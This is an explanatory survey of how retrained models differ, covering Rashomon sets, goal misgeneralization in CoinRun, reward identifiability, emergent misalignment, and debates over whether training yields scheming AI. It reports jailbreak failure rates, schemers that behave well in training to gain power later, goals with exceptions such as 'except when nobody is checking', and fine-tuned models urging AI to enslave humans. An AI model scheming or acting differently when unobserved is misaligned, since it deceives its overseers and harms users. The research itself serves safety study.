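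For text, they pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. To measure stereotyping, they measured how much closer a model rated "a woman is walking" than "a man is walking" to the same sentence about a nurse, a mechanic or another worker. They then correlated these gaps with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across runs, while performance on the task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. In a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining run tended to be alike.

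Models that differ only in their fine-tuning can behave just as differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on held-out sentences. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

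The low-scoring models seem to have learned that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This shortcut nearly always worked in training. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that the models that used the shortcut and those that used grammar lie in separate low-error regions of parameter space. This is strong evidence that the models learned two different solutions, since random errors would not sort them into two such groups.

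In the same experiment, all 100 models also gave the wrong label to the same 526 of the 9,815 held-out test examples. Some of those examples had arguably incorrect labels in the dataset, and others required counting or knowledge of the world.

### Sets of equally good models

Each retraining run draws a model from the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform nearly equally well. Leo Breiman named the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The models in a large Rashomon set can still make the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore measures the number of near-optimal models separately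 from their disagreement on individual inputs.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures of disagreement between competing models. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model contradicts the chosen model. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases for which any single competing model contradicts it. In the paper's example, the data are four groups of 25 points at the corners of a square, and the label is positive when exactly one coordinate is 1. No straight line separates the labels, so a linear classifier can get at most three corners right. Four different classifiers do so, each wrong at a different corner. Any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 points, so the discrepancy is 50 percent, but every point gets a different label from some competing model, so the ambiguity is 100 percent.

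They also proved that discrepancy is at most 2R + ε, where R is the chosen model's error rate and ε is the extra error allowed to its competitors. This holds because at least one model is wrong whenever two disagree. If two models each err on 1 percent of cases from a distribution, they can disagree on at most 2 percent of those cases. This explains why accurate models behave so similarly in held-out tests. The bound doesn't guarantee similar behavior on new kinds of input, where the error rates are unknown.

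In a well-known dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1 percent less accurate than the best one but gave the opposite prediction for more than 17 percent of people. For 44 percent of people, the prediction depended on which model within that 1 percent margin was chosen. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a related check called self-consistency, which measures how often a person's prediction stays the same when the model is retrained on different samples of the same size.

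For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues could search the set exhaustively for the model that disagreed most, but exhaustive search is infeasible for neural networks. Retraining finds only the models that training tends to produce, so it can understate the disagreement. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) instead randomly switches off parts of one trained network while it makes predictions, which takes less compute than retraining. But the resulting models are all variants of one network, so they may miss a solution in a distant region of parameter space.

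### Language models trained from different seeds

Later work repeated the expensive first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the five existing ones, for a total of ten runs at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across random seeds, except in two runs of the largest model whose training had been unstable.

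Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 by the end of training. If each question had four equally popular answers, two models with that kappa would give the same answer about 63 percent of the time.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that models from the same collection gave to the next token. The models first became more similar as they learned how common each word is, then less similar as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended up about as different from one another as they had been at the start. The models got better at predicting text at every stage.

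Convergence also varied with word frequency. The models came to agree on common words such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare words at the end of training than at the start. One would expect this if the data determine behavior only where examples are plentiful.

Larger models have similarly stable scores on ordinary benchmarks. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. Their average accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was 70.1 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points at the end of training. Ordinary benchmarks like HellaSwag were not designed to expose differences between runs.

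### How alignment behavior varies between runs

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and people try to get around this by disguising the requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training data determine which disguises work. They started with billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 collections of text, using three random seeds for each collection. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 disguised requests.

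| What two models share | Correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but a different run | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Even unrelated models respond similarly in many cases, because some requests are easier to refuse than others. The particular pretraining run accounts for far more of the remaining differences than the data does. The data had more influence on the overall failure rate, accounting for about half of its variation.

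Models pretrained on the same data with the same seed had failures that were only slightly more correlated than those of models trained with different seeds (0.844 compared with 0.814). Tiny differences in how the chips carry out the calculations were enough to make the same-seed models differ. Recording the seed would therefore not let a developer recreate a model with the same weaknesses.

An engineer who repeated only the safety training would have seen a correlation of 0.984 and might have concluded that the data determine the model's behavior. But McCoy and colleagues found enormous variation when they repeated only the last stage of training. Which stage matters depends on the behavior being tested, so both should be repeated where possible.

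Several other studies found an effect that appeared in every run but varied in size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data. They always became more harmful than the original, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) trained a model three times to change the style of its replies. Stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points, though only the largest increase was clearly distinguishable from zero on its own.

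Retraining with a different seed can change even the sign of a measured result. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that reason before deciding whether to act, repeated its reinforcement learning with three seeds. With a reward for accuracy, its measure of behavioral dependence was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two reward schemes it compared, so a single run of each could have supported either conclusion.

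Any claimed effect of a training method therefore has to exceed the spread between identical runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that this spread was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. Many researchers still lack the computing power to measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 combinations of models and fine-tuning data for emergent misalignment, but repeating them all with several seeds would have taken too much computing power, so its error bars leave out most of the variation between training runs.

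There is some evidence that different training runs on the same data lead to similar emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to look for better-behaved models that fit the data equally well, and found no convincing ones. Such models may still exist, because changing the schedule explores only some of the ways to fit the data.

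### When all the runs agree

Agreement between runs can come from the data or from a tendency that all the runs share. An experiment in algebra distinguishes these causes because its training data fit two rules exactly. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, as adding hours on a clock does. The researchers chose two groups with 120 elements each whose operation tables agree on 7,920 of the 14,400 possible pairs, and trained small networks only on those pairs.

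Of 100 networks with different starting weights, about four learned all of one table and about six learned all of the other. The rest fitted the training pairs without learning either table. An ordinary held-out test would not have distinguished these networks. When the researchers trained on 60 percent of the shared pairs, the networks always got the other 40 percent right, whatever they did on the pairs where the tables differ.

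With a smaller pair of groups, the researchers trained 10,000 networks. One table won in 6.5 percent of them and the other in 0.5 percent. Someone who trained ten networks would have a 95 percent chance of missing the rarer outcome, and would need to train about 600 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. In general, if ten runs all behave alike, a different behavior could still occur in up to about 26 percent of runs, at the 95 percent confidence level.

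With a third pair of groups, the networks always learned the table in which the order of the two elements makes no difference. The other table fitted the training data just as well, so the agreement reflected a bias in the networks. The researchers suspected a bias toward simpler groups but could not find a measure of simplicity that always predicted which table the networks would learn.

Retrained models may agree because their architecture favors one rule, and changing the architecture can reveal this. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* trained networks on data that fit both a counting rule and a hierarchical rule. With brackets, for instance, a counting rule might require equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a hierarchical rule might require them to nest properly. The string ")(" satisfies only the counting rule. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence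 one item at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers learned different rules depending on their seed and settings, so retraining only LSTMs would have wrongly suggested that the data determined the rule.

D'Amour and colleagues describe their results as a conservative indicator of underspecification because they mostly changed only the random seed. An engineer should therefore also vary the architecture, the training method and the way starting values are chosen, as long as the held-out scores stay equal. A more aggressive approach is to deliberately train models to disagree.

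### Cost and coverage

Developers rarely train their largest models more than once. Even for the relatively small models in the original Pythia collection, *Pythia* (2023) estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars, and its developers decided to train each model once. Chang and colleagues report that each of the ten 7-billion-parameter runs by Madaan and colleagues took about 15,000 hours of A100 chip time.

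Retraining small models instead is practical, but their variation may not show how much larger models would vary. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models converge more, which suggests that tests on small models overestimate the problem. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, however, the gap between models that shared a pretraining run and models that shared only its data shrank only from 0.20 at 150 million parameters to 0.17 at a billion. In the 2020 image tests, the larger BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs but more on those with altered contrast.

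The test also depends on choosing the right stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues evaluated 100 BERT models on a dozen tests of language understanding, including spelling errors, negation and numerical reasoning. A model's rank on one test was usually a poor predictor of its rank on another, unless both tests targeted the same weakness. Passing several stress tests is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on a kind of input that none of them covers.

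A fixed stress test can also expose one model's weaknesses but miss another's. In a simplified network with random first-layer weights, D'Amour and colleagues showed that two models with the same held-out error can be sensitive to different shifts in the inputs. A small shift chosen against one model tripled its error but hardly affected the other. An engineer who finds a weakness in one training run and confirms that it is absent from a second still has to test the second for other weaknesses.

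Stress tests for a software agent may lack a case where two possible goals, such as helping users and winning their approval, lead to different actions. Without such a case, a hundred retrained copies could pass the same tests, and the results would not show which goal each copy has.

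## When several goals fit the same training

Two goals fit the same training if they call for the same actions in every training situation. In situations where they call for different actions, the model's behavior depends on something other than the training data. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a model stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) was the first to demonstrate this failure experimentally, using simple video games.

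### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and gets past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train networks to play it, on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The networks earned 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. In all of these levels the coin was at the right end, next to a wall, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward.

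In test levels with the coin in a random place, the trained agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the right-hand end of the level. It still avoided obstacles and enemies, so its skills had carried over. Agents trained from different random seeds behaved the same way.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To find out how often, the researchers measured how many coins an agent would collect if it could not see them. The real agents missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it, so the coin influenced them somewhat even when it had always been at the end in training.

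The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. However, the test levels also had randomly placed coins, so they were no longer a kind of level missing from training. The result shows that a small amount of the right data can determine which goal an agent learns, but it is weaker evidence about what happens without such data.

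In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment with the coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of each training level. The agent then collected coins anywhere in a level, even though most of the test positions had never occurred in training. A little variation in coin position was enough for the agent to learn a rule that worked far outside the training range.

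Variation helped less in a maze game where a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues first trained the agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner wherever they put the cheese in the test. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The 2 percent figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

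*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a wrong goal can survive training when the situations that expose it are rare. Suppose the coin is away from the right end in 1 of 10,000 levels, and an agent that always goes right misses it there. The agent's average reward is only 0.01 percent below the maximum, so training for average reward barely penalizes the wrong goal. The paper instead recommends training methods that look for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's. On that rare level, the regret is the full value of the coin. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports another remedy, in which the agent keeps learning in levels with moved coins but gets no reward information from them.

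### Which goal did the agent learn?

"Go to the wall" fits the CoinRun agent's training as well as "go right" does, because the coin was always next to a wall. The networks had an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and they were highest next to the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

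The researchers then made the wall passable. The agent reached it in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimates favored staying. The two parts had generalized differently from the same training, so someone who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted the agent's actions.

Sometimes several goals fit the training data equally well. In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials (excluding those in which the red line blocked the way). This behavior is correct if the designers wanted the agent to seek yellow things, but a failure if they wanted it to seek lines.

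The two goals don't have to match perfectly in training either. In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

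Claiming that an agent pursues a goal requires a test that distinguishes pursuit from confusion. Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent's path is better explained by a target it is heading for or by a fixed rule based on what is directly in front of it. On a 20-by-20 grid, the method gave paths to a wrong target a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7 percent for paths that wandered after the starting point changed. The calculation requires a list of all possible goals, so it is impractical for large environments.

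### What behavior reveals about a reward

Engineers sometimes try to infer a goal from behavior, for example by watching an expert and inferring the reward function, which gives the value of each possible step. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined even with unlimited data.

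One source of ambiguity is harmless. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is a number below 1 by which future rewards lose value at each step. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the best actions stay the same. Watching an expert therefore can't reveal Φ, but choosing good actions doesn't require knowing it.

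Another ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in both cases. Another reward function gives −12.75 for A and 14.75 for B. Both functions average 1, so an expert would act the same way under either, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Now suppose that in a new environment the same action leads to A 90 percent of the time. The true reward still averages 1, but the other function averages 0.9·(−12.75) + 0.1·14.75 = −10.

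With other choices for A and B, we can make the average anything we like in the new environment while keeping it at 1 in the old one. Skalse and colleagues prove that we can do this simultaneously for every action whose outcome probabilities change, provided that rewards may depend on an action's outcome, as they do here. A reward learned from demonstrations can therefore be correct about everything in training but arbitrary after the change.

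Comparisons can reveal more about the reward than demonstrations can. A common model assumes that human judges prefer the better of two pieces of behavior with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference in total reward. They would then choose the better one 73 percent of the time when the difference is 1 and 88 percent when it is 2, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the difference. With unlimited comparisons covering pieces of every length, the data determine the reward for every step that is possible in training. Judges who never made mistakes would reveal less, because their choices would show only which piece had the higher total reward, not by how much.

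Both results depend on an exact model of human error, but Skalse and colleagues point out that real people rarely fit such models. Comparisons also don't determine the reward for steps that were impossible in training, such as going through a door that was always locked.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the person acts almost rationally. A chess player who keeps losing may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. In general, a planner p turns a person's reward R into actions. A reversed planner does with any reward what p does with the negative of that reward, so it produces the same behavior from −R as p does from R.

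Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the two explanations agree in all of them. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and reversing both parts adds very little to that length. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior. The researchers argue, less formally, that a realistic account of human biases is more complicated than these. They conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions about rationality that observation cannot supply.

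This result matters less for predicting a trained model's behavior than it seems to. The two explanations of the chess player predict the same moves in every game, so we can predict the next move without choosing between them. The choice matters when building a second system to help the player, since that system would pursue either R or its opposite. In CoinRun, by contrast, "go right" and "go to the coin" predict different actions once the coin is moved.

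### The counting argument

Some researchers argue that if a few of the goals that fit the training are acceptable and a great many are not, a trained model probably has a bad one. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, discusses a version of this argument about "schemers", models that perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. A very wide range of goals could motivate scheming, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, so in that sense more schemers than non-schemers fit the training.

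Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it. Overall, Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, aware of its situation, and trained by the usual methods on long real-world tasks.

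Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training problems has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem, yet trained networks generalize.

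As a smaller example, a function of 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible cases. Suppose we label 1,000,000 of them and every label equals the first input. The other 48,576 cases can have any labels, so 2^48,576 functions fit the data. For each unlabeled case, exactly half of these functions answer yes and half answer no. If all of them were equally likely, the million labels would not help predict the next case. A function picked at random from them would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting at least 51 percent of the remaining cases right.

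If training picked all fitting functions with equal probability, networks would therefore be unable to learn. They do learn, so training favors some fitting functions over others. Networks can still represent the bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail in this way. These networks got fewer than 53 percent of test examples right, where guessing gives 50 percent. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent, although its solution lay close to many of the bad ones in parameter space.

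Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility. Its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Counting goals might make scheming almost certain, but dividing the outcomes into "schemer" and "not a schemer" makes it 50 percent. They put the probability of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. To justify such a low number, they need evidence that training disfavors schemers, in addition to refuting an argument for scheming. They suggest, for instance, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues.

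Carlsmith replied to the essay with an analogy. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should think it highly likely that he ate Chinese food. We then learn that he played golf last week, though the city has 1,000 movie theaters and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrong about his leisure, but that gives us no reason to think he avoids Chinese food. Similarly, evidence that training avoids overfitting doesn't show that it avoids producing schemers. Carlsmith added that direct evidence about which models training tends to produce would quickly outweigh any count.

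The restaurant analogy is fair to the looser argument, which claims only that scheming deserves some weight, but the analogy gives no reason to keep a particular probability. Counting restaurants is informative because the number of each kind tends to be proportional to its customers. The number of possible goals has no similar connection to what training produces.

### What a weighted count would show

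Oliver Habryka, who defends a form of the argument, replied to such objections that a count can give each possibility its own weight. The example with 20 inputs shows how much weighting matters. Suppose a function's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, in line with the preference for simple functions found in trained networks. A rule with one exception must specify the exceptional case, which takes 20 extra bits, so it has about a millionth of the weight of the simple rule "copy the first input". The 48,576 possible rules with one exception together have about 4.6 percent of the simple rule's weight. If we count every possible set of exceptions among the unlabeled cases, the simple rule still has over 95 percent of the total weight, and the chance of an exception in any particular case is about one in a million.

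The weighted count therefore allows learning, but it reduces a rule's weight according to the length of its exception's description, not the number of cases the exception covers. Suppose the unlabeled cases include all 32,768 in which the last five inputs are "yes". The rule "copy the first input, but reverse it when the last five inputs are all yes" needs only about 19 extra bits to specify the five inputs and their values. It is about as likely as a rule with a single exception, although it differs from "copy the first input" in 32,768 cases. If training had held one whole input constant, as in the XOR example, naming that input would take fewer than five bits, so the rival rule would have about a twentieth of the simple rule's weight.

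The dangerous exceptions to a model's goals are therefore the ones the model can express briefly. Listing 400 unrelated occasions takes a long description, but "except when nobody is checking" may be short for a model that already represents whether anyone is checking.

Habryka claimed that most goals remain bad under every reasonable weighting. Zack M. Davis, a writer on AI alignment, answered with the CoinRun experiment. After the researchers moved the coin in a few percent of levels, astronomically many strange policies still fitted the training, such as collecting the coin in exactly those levels and going right in all others. But the agents learned to collect the coin, presumably because the strange policies are more complicated. Habryka replied that the unwanted generalizations still vastly outweigh the wanted ones. Davis asked why deep learning then succeeds at recognizing images or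 at following instructions in languages that hardly appear in the instruction data. Davis also stressed that this does not make alignment easy.

CoinRun supports Davis's point about strange policies, but the original experiment also supports part of the worry. Before the researchers moved any coins, the agents had learned to go right, which was apparently easier to learn than the intended goal. A preference for simple functions can therefore favor a wrong goal when that goal is simple, even though it eliminates complicated ones.

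The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger used a weighted count to argue that schemers are likely. If a computer program is chosen by tossing a coin for each bit, it has a property that requires n particular bits with probability 2^(−n). This count correctly predicts that models won't just memorize their data, since memorizing requires many particular bits. Now suppose that an acceptable goal requires 30 particular bits, while having a long-term goal of any kind requires only 20. Schemers would then be 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely as models with an acceptable goal. If the two numbers were swapped, schemers would be the less likely outcome by the same factor. Hubinger acknowledged that one could dispute which number is smaller, and Belrose replied that there is no reason to expect arguments about random programs to apply to neural networks.

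In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model could save by having a simpler goal. Any capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward anyway, so a simpler goal only shortens the pointer to the concept the model pursues. Even with 2^50 concepts, a pointer needs an average of at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. The extra reasoning that scheming requires might outweigh this saving.

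The same 50 bits are negligible as a saving in parameters, but in a count of random programs they change the odds by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. Which of the two calculations is closer to the truth depends on how training selects among networks, and we can't determine that by counting goals.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how large a region of parameter space behaves almost exactly like a given network. For a language model with 31 million parameters, the chance that random starting weights would land in that region is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They also found that networks that overfit and generalize badly occupy smaller regions than networks that generalize well. If training tends to find larger regions, this would help explain why it avoids solutions that generalize badly.

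This supports Belrose and Pope's account of overfitting, but the comparison is between networks that do well on held-out data and networks that do badly. A model that goes right and a model that goes to the coin would both do well on held-out levels from the original training distribution. To apply the method to goals, researchers would have to compare the regions of two such models and assume that training selects networks roughly in proportion to the size of their regions. Scherlis and Belrose think the strictest version of this assumption is probably false, though they endorse weaker ones.

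### Training that agrees with two behaviors

A more direct approach is to train a model on prompts for which two behaviors agree, then test it on prompts for which they differ. Xu, Westover and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible …* with large language models, usually a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen. They call the method behavior-compatible training.

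In one experiment, every training prompt contained a tag asking for an answer in English. The rules "follow the tag" and "always answer in English" both give English answers on these prompts. The model already followed language tags before the training, so it already answered these prompts in English. After the training, it answered in English even when the tag asked for Spanish.

Xu, Westover and colleagues count a behavior as transferred if the model switches to the alternative on the test prompts and keeps more than 90 percent of its original score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The table shows some of their results.

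| Instruction in training | Instruction in the test | Behavior in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tag asks for English | Tag asks for Spanish | Answers in English |
| Tag asks for Spanish | Tag asks for English | Follows the tag |
| Tag asks for English, French or German | Tag asks for Spanish | Follows the tag |
| Tag asks for English, British English or Scottish English | Tag asks for Spanish | Answers in a form of English |
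| Write like a child if x is below 0.9, otherwise formally; x is below 0.9 | The same rule; x is above 0.9 | Writes like a child |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Mentions cats |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Mentions plants |

Varied examples made transfer less likely. When the tag could ask for English, French or German, the model had to read the tag to answer correctly, and it then also followed a tag for Spanish, which it had not seen in this training. Tags for three varieties of English did not have this effect. The number of tags therefore matters less than whether they require clearly different answers. This resembles the CoinRun result, in which moving the coin in some levels made its position an unreliable guide.

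Swapping English and Spanish reversed the outcome, although the experiments have the same structure. The researchers suggest this happened because Qwen saw much more English than Spanish in its earlier training, but find this explanation unsatisfying because they thought of it only after seeing the result. Counting the functions that fit the data would not predict the difference, since swapping the names of the languages leaves the count unchanged.

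Transfer was especially common when prompts contained a threshold or another switch. The results were the same when the switch was the year, with training prompts set in 2025 and test prompts set in 2026. Transfer was much less common when the researchers removed the rule and told the model which style to use. The training and test prompts in the threshold experiments differ in only a few characters, which may make the behavior unusually easy to change. Xu, Westover and colleagues therefore recommend trying reworded prompts as well in such experiments.

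They compared four training methods. In off-policy fine-tuning, the model learns from another model's answers, and in self-distillation it learns from its own. The other two methods used reinforcement learning with different rewards. All four could cause transfer, and off-policy fine-tuning did so most often. The teacher also followed the instructions in the test prompts, so the model was not copying the alternative behavior from it. Replacing 90 percent of the training examples with unrelated instruction-following examples generally did not prevent transfer.

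One possible cause is that training methods often favor small weights. Suppose a model's tendency to write like a child is a + b·f, where f is 1 when the switch for childlike writing is on and 0 when it is off. At first a = 0 and b = 2, so the tendency is 2 with the switch on and 0 with it off. If the switch is on in every training example, the data determine only the sum a + b = 2. The smallest weights with that sum, measured by a² + b², are a = 1 and b = 1. Training that moves the weights to these values keeps the tendency at 2 with the switch on but raises it from 0 to 1 with the switch off.

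Xu, Westover and colleagues discuss a similar linear model but doubt that it is the full explanation, because it doesn't account for why the trained model lost the ability to follow the switch sooner than other abilities that the training didn't use. They also considered whether ignoring the instruction might help the model match its training examples better, but this can't explain the result under self-distillation, where the examples are the model's own answers. They suspect that no short theory predicts every case, since changes as small as replacing elephants and cats with plants and animals can reverse the result.

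A reader of the first version suggested that some of the transfer might be a side effect of a general decline in instruction-following. In response, the researchers repeated the analysis, counting transfer only if the model also kept more than 90 percent of its original performance on Olympiad problems, which test reasoning, and on FollowBench, which tests instruction-following. Self-distillation did better than before because it damaged the model's other abilities less. The other main findings held.

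The researchers did not choose their experiments at random, so the results can't be used to estimate how often transfer happens in general. But the results do show that further training can change a model's behavior on other prompts even when the new examples agree with what the model already does.

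## Narrow training that changes behavior elsewhere

Unlike behavior-compatible training, most fine-tuning teaches a model something new, and this can change its behavior on inputs with no obvious connection to the training data. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on harmful examples of one narrow kind also gives harmful answers on other subjects.

### The insecure-code experiment

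Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The trained models then wrote that AI should enslave humans, and they gave dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, in that experiment, 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excludes gibberish.

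Betley and colleagues also trained models on nearly the same flawed code, presented as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the apparent purpose of the code matters more than the code itself. Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and did not find this contrast. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

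The effect does not depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every incorrect data set caused broad misalignment, and the matching correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, although it gives the model no bad answers to copy.

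Narrow training causes much more bad behavior outside the training subject in some models than in others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measured eight behaviors, such as deception and discrimination, on prompts outside that subject. Its score is the increase in a behavior as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model deceives in 20 percent of answers before training and 60 percent after, the score is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. Averaged over 13 data sets, the overall score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's low score may be partly due to the training method, which adjusted the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

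The choice of test questions can also hide a change in behavior. Across the eight models in that benchmark, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, which are the standard test, but raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

### Harmless data with odd effects

Narrow training can have broad effects even when no example is harmful. Betley and colleagues call this weird generalization. In one case, training a model on outdated bird names led it to behave as if it were in the nineteenth century. The training answers fit two descriptions, "use old names for birds" and "write like someone from the period when people used these names". Old bird names presumably occur mostly in old texts, so a model pretrained on those texts already associates the names with much else about the period.

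Anders Woodruff found that training a model to express unpopular aesthetic preferences can also cause misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the training answers, which expresses a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Engineers can preview such effects for some data sets by putting the examples in a prompt instead of training on them, according to *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, but this failed for the bird names.

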